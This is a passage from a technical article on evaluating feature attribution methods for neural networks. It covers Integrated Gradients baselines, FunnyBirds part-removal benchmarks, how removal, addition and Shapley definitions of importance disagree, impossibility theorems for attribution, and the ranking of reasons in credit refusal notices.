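- Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20). Occlusion, which covers parts of the image, depended on the baseline in the same way.
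- GradCAM and two other methods that mark only positive evidence passed on positive evidence, scored against a smoothed answer key.

The Integrated Gradients result is especially useful because the two baselines are so similar that few people would see the difference. Nobody knows the correct baseline for a real photograph.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check the usual faithfulness tests, which insert or delete pixels and measure the change in output. They ranked the attribution methods by each test and by agreement with the known answer, then calculated the correlation between the rankings.

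| Test | Correlation with the known answer, erratic behaviour on | Erratic behaviour off |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The insertion ranking was essentially unrelated to the true ranking with the erratic behaviour on, and only moderately related even with it off, so unfamiliar inputs don't fully explain the mismatch.

The answer key for a hand-set network also depends on which output is being explained. Zhang and colleagues say that every coloured pixel matters equally, and that pixels of other colours count against the winning colour because of the softmax. Suppose that an image has three red pixels, two green and one blue, and that these totals go straight into the softmax. The probability of red is 0.67. Removing a red pixel lowers it by 0.24, while removing a green one raises it by 0.12 and removing the blue one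 raises it by 0.04. If the output is the probability, the pixels don't matter equally. If the output is the red total, the green and blue pixels don't matter at all.

The main doubt is whether the findings carry over to trained networks. A single failure refutes the claim that a method works on any network of a certain type, but passing proves much less, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They also suggest that a method which fails here can't be reliable elsewhere. This assumes that the network is typical, and they concede that it doesn't fully resemble a trained one. One obvious difference is its colour detectors. Each responds to a single value and, for every pixel that matters, is at the tip of a narrow spike, where the gradient is undefined. This is an odd place to test methods that depend on gradients. Zhang and colleagues did see similar behaviour on a network trained on ImageNet, but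 the evidence they show is a set of example images, with no known answer to compare them with.

### Removing parts of the input

The third approach works on a network that somebody has trained in the ordinary way. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-generated birds by Hesse and colleagues. Each bird has a beak, an eye, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and the combination of part variants determines which of 50 classes it belongs to. Because the program that draws the birds can leave out a part and show the background behind it, the true importance of part $j$ is simply

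$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

where $x\setminus S_j$ is the same image without that part. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the network has seen such images before. This answers the complaint that removal tests run networks on unfamiliar inputs, though Haufe and colleagues' objection that removal also credits suppressors still applies.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable classes. They made time series by recording the distance from each silhouette's centre to successive points along its outline, so removing a wing changes a stretch of the series. For tables, they trained a network on three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and defined a feature's importance as the change in output when its value drops by one step.

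They then tested nine attribution methods. The table shows the similarity score, which measures how much two distributions of importance overlap. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
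| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

On the silhouettes, the scores were low and too close to rank the methods, since the variation between images was often larger than the average score. LIME scored worst on similarity but best, at 0.932, on a second measure, which checks whether important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones. LIME starts by separating the bird from the background, so it assigns credit to the bird but not to the right parts of it. Kernel SHAP's near-zero score on time series may have a practical cause, since it treated each time step as a separate feature and there could be more than a thousand.

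Gradient's near-perfect score on the table follows largely from the definition of importance. A gradient measures how fast the output changes for a tiny change in a feature, which is almost what a one-step drop measures. The rule behind the labels is

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that the network's output is the sum on the left, and take the input $(1,\,0.5,\,0.9)$.

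| Feature | Loss when the value drops by 0.01 | Loss when the value drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$ | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| $x_2=0.5$ | 0.0028 | 0.18 |
| $x_3=0.9$ | 0.0003 | 0.12 |

The sine curve is flat at its peak, so a small drop in $x_1$ changes almost nothing. But $x_1$ supplies most of the sum, and of the three removals, only setting $x_1$ to zero changes the class. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP all used a baseline of zero in this experiment, so they estimate something closer to the right-hand column and lost points for measuring a different quantity.

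### Removing, adding and averaging

Measuring importance by removing features assumes a definition of importance, even if everyone agrees on how to represent a missing feature. Take $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1, and let 0 stand for a missing feature. A bird classifier would behave like this if either the beak or the wings were enough to identify the species. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, but adding either one to the empty input $(0,0)$ raises the output from 0 to 1.

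*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's marginal contribution to a group as the change in the group's value when the feature joins it. The removal result is the feature's marginal contribution to the group of all other features, and the addition result is its marginal contribution to the empty group. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of these two results.

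| Definition | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the full input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add it to an empty input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |

All three rows describe the same function correctly, but the choice among them can also change which feature ranks first. Suppose a third feature, the tail, adds ½ to the output on its own, so that $f=\max(x_1,x_2)+\tfrac12x_3$. At $(1,1,1)$, the tail scores ½ by both removal and addition. The other two features each score 0 by removal and 1 by addition, so the tail ranks first by removal and last by addition. The Shapley values are all ½, so on a benchmark that uses removal, exact Shapley values would have a similarity score of only ⅓.

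Redundancy of this kind is quite plausible for FunnyBirds. Its 50 classes are a small fraction of the possible combinations of parts, so a few parts may be enough to identify a class, and removing any one part could then have little effect. For a classifier that needs both of two parts, as in $f=x_1x_2$, the results are reversed, with removal giving each part a score of 1 and addition giving each a score of 0.

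Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of function to criticise tests that remove features one at a time, because whichever feature is removed first appears useless. Looking for the set of features that is sufficient by itself does not help either. Rashid and colleagues describe an ideal ground truth as a set that gives the same output as the whole input, but in the maximum example $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_1,x_2\}$ all qualify.

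A designer can avoid choosing a definition by reporting more than one number per part. A bird with six parts has $2^6=64$ combinations of present and missing parts. Running the network on all 64 would show exactly how it responds to each one, and anyone could calculate removal, addition or Shapley scores from the results. The designer would need a definition only to reduce the 64 outputs to six scores. This would not work for an image with thousands of separate pixels, and it would not show which feature of a beak the network detects.

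### What nobody can infer from a Shapley value

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the choice of definition also limits what people can conclude from an attribution. They consider methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus its average over a baseline, and linear, meaning that in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

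When a model has only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to be $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. Suppose $x=0.1$, the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, and we want to know whether the output changes when the feature moves by up to 0.2. The answer depends only on the model's behaviour between −0.1 and 0.3, but the attribution also depends on its behaviour elsewhere between −1 and 1.

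| Model | Between −0.1 and 0.3 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | Flat | 0 |
| 0 up to 0.3, then falls with slope 8.16 | Flat | 1 |
| $x$ up to 0.3, then rises with slope 1.82 | Rises with slope 1 | 0 |

The flat model and the rising model both get an attribution of 0, while two models that are identical near $x$ get 0 and 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near $x$ and any attribution, some model has both, as long as the models considered are flexible enough away from $x$ and the baseline includes points outside the neighbourhood. Neural networks usually meet these conditions. So if a user decides between two kinds of local behaviour from the attribution alone, the guaranteed rate of correct detections is no higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms, which is no better than guessing.

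This doesn't contradict the dummy axiom, under which a feature the model never uses gets zero. The mistake is to infer from a zero that the model doesn't use the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this inference, concluding that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't exclude the possibility that training rarely produces such models, so they tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict, from the attributions, whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They got the true answers by running each network on 20 copies of the input with the feature shifted slightly. SHAP and Integrated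 Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

These results help to explain why Gradient led in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' table, where the ground truth was also local. They show that a Shapley value is the wrong quantity for someone who wants to know what happens when a feature changes a little, not that SHAP miscalculates Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues advise that person to define the question precisely and then run the model many times to answer it, which may not require an attribution method.

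### Faithfulness tests that choose different winners

Researchers who can't remove parts cleanly usually fall back on a faithfulness criterion, a formula that scores an attribution by how the model responds to altered inputs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight such criteria and prove that three of them can reverse each other's rankings:

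- infidelity, the squared difference between the change in output that the attribution predicts and the actual change (lower is better)
- sufficiency, the drop in output when only the highest-ranked features remain (lower is better)
- comprehensiveness, the drop in output after removing the highest-ranked features (higher is better)

Their example has four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the top two features of each for the last two criteria.

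| Attribution | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion ranks a different attribution first. The first attribution matches the single removals exactly, so a part-removal benchmark would give it a perfect score. It is the worst of the three on comprehensiveness, which removes two features at once. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. But the output for every relevant combination of features is known here, so better measurement can't resolve the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because an attribution doesn't come with a definition of what it is supposed to show about the model. Someone has to decide whether it should show that the highlighted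 features are enough for the output, that the output depends on them, or that the scores predict particular changes.

Shanklin and colleagues think the setting can sometimes settle the question, and they examine the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit. A notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, which, under the official interpretation, must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values computed relative to the profile of an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues see good reason to use an applicant who only just qualified, since the notice should tell people where they fell short.

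The Shapley value divides a joint effect among the factors involved instead of counting it in full for each, and Shanklin and colleagues accept this as a reason for the bank's ranking. But a notice should also direct applicants to the problems most worth correcting, and dividing the effect can hide these. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. The applicant would also have no reason to check the lender's record of credit use for errors.

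Ranking the reasons by individual removal would fix this case but fail in another. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as in the maximum example, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Removal therefore gives both factors zero, and the notice mentions neither.
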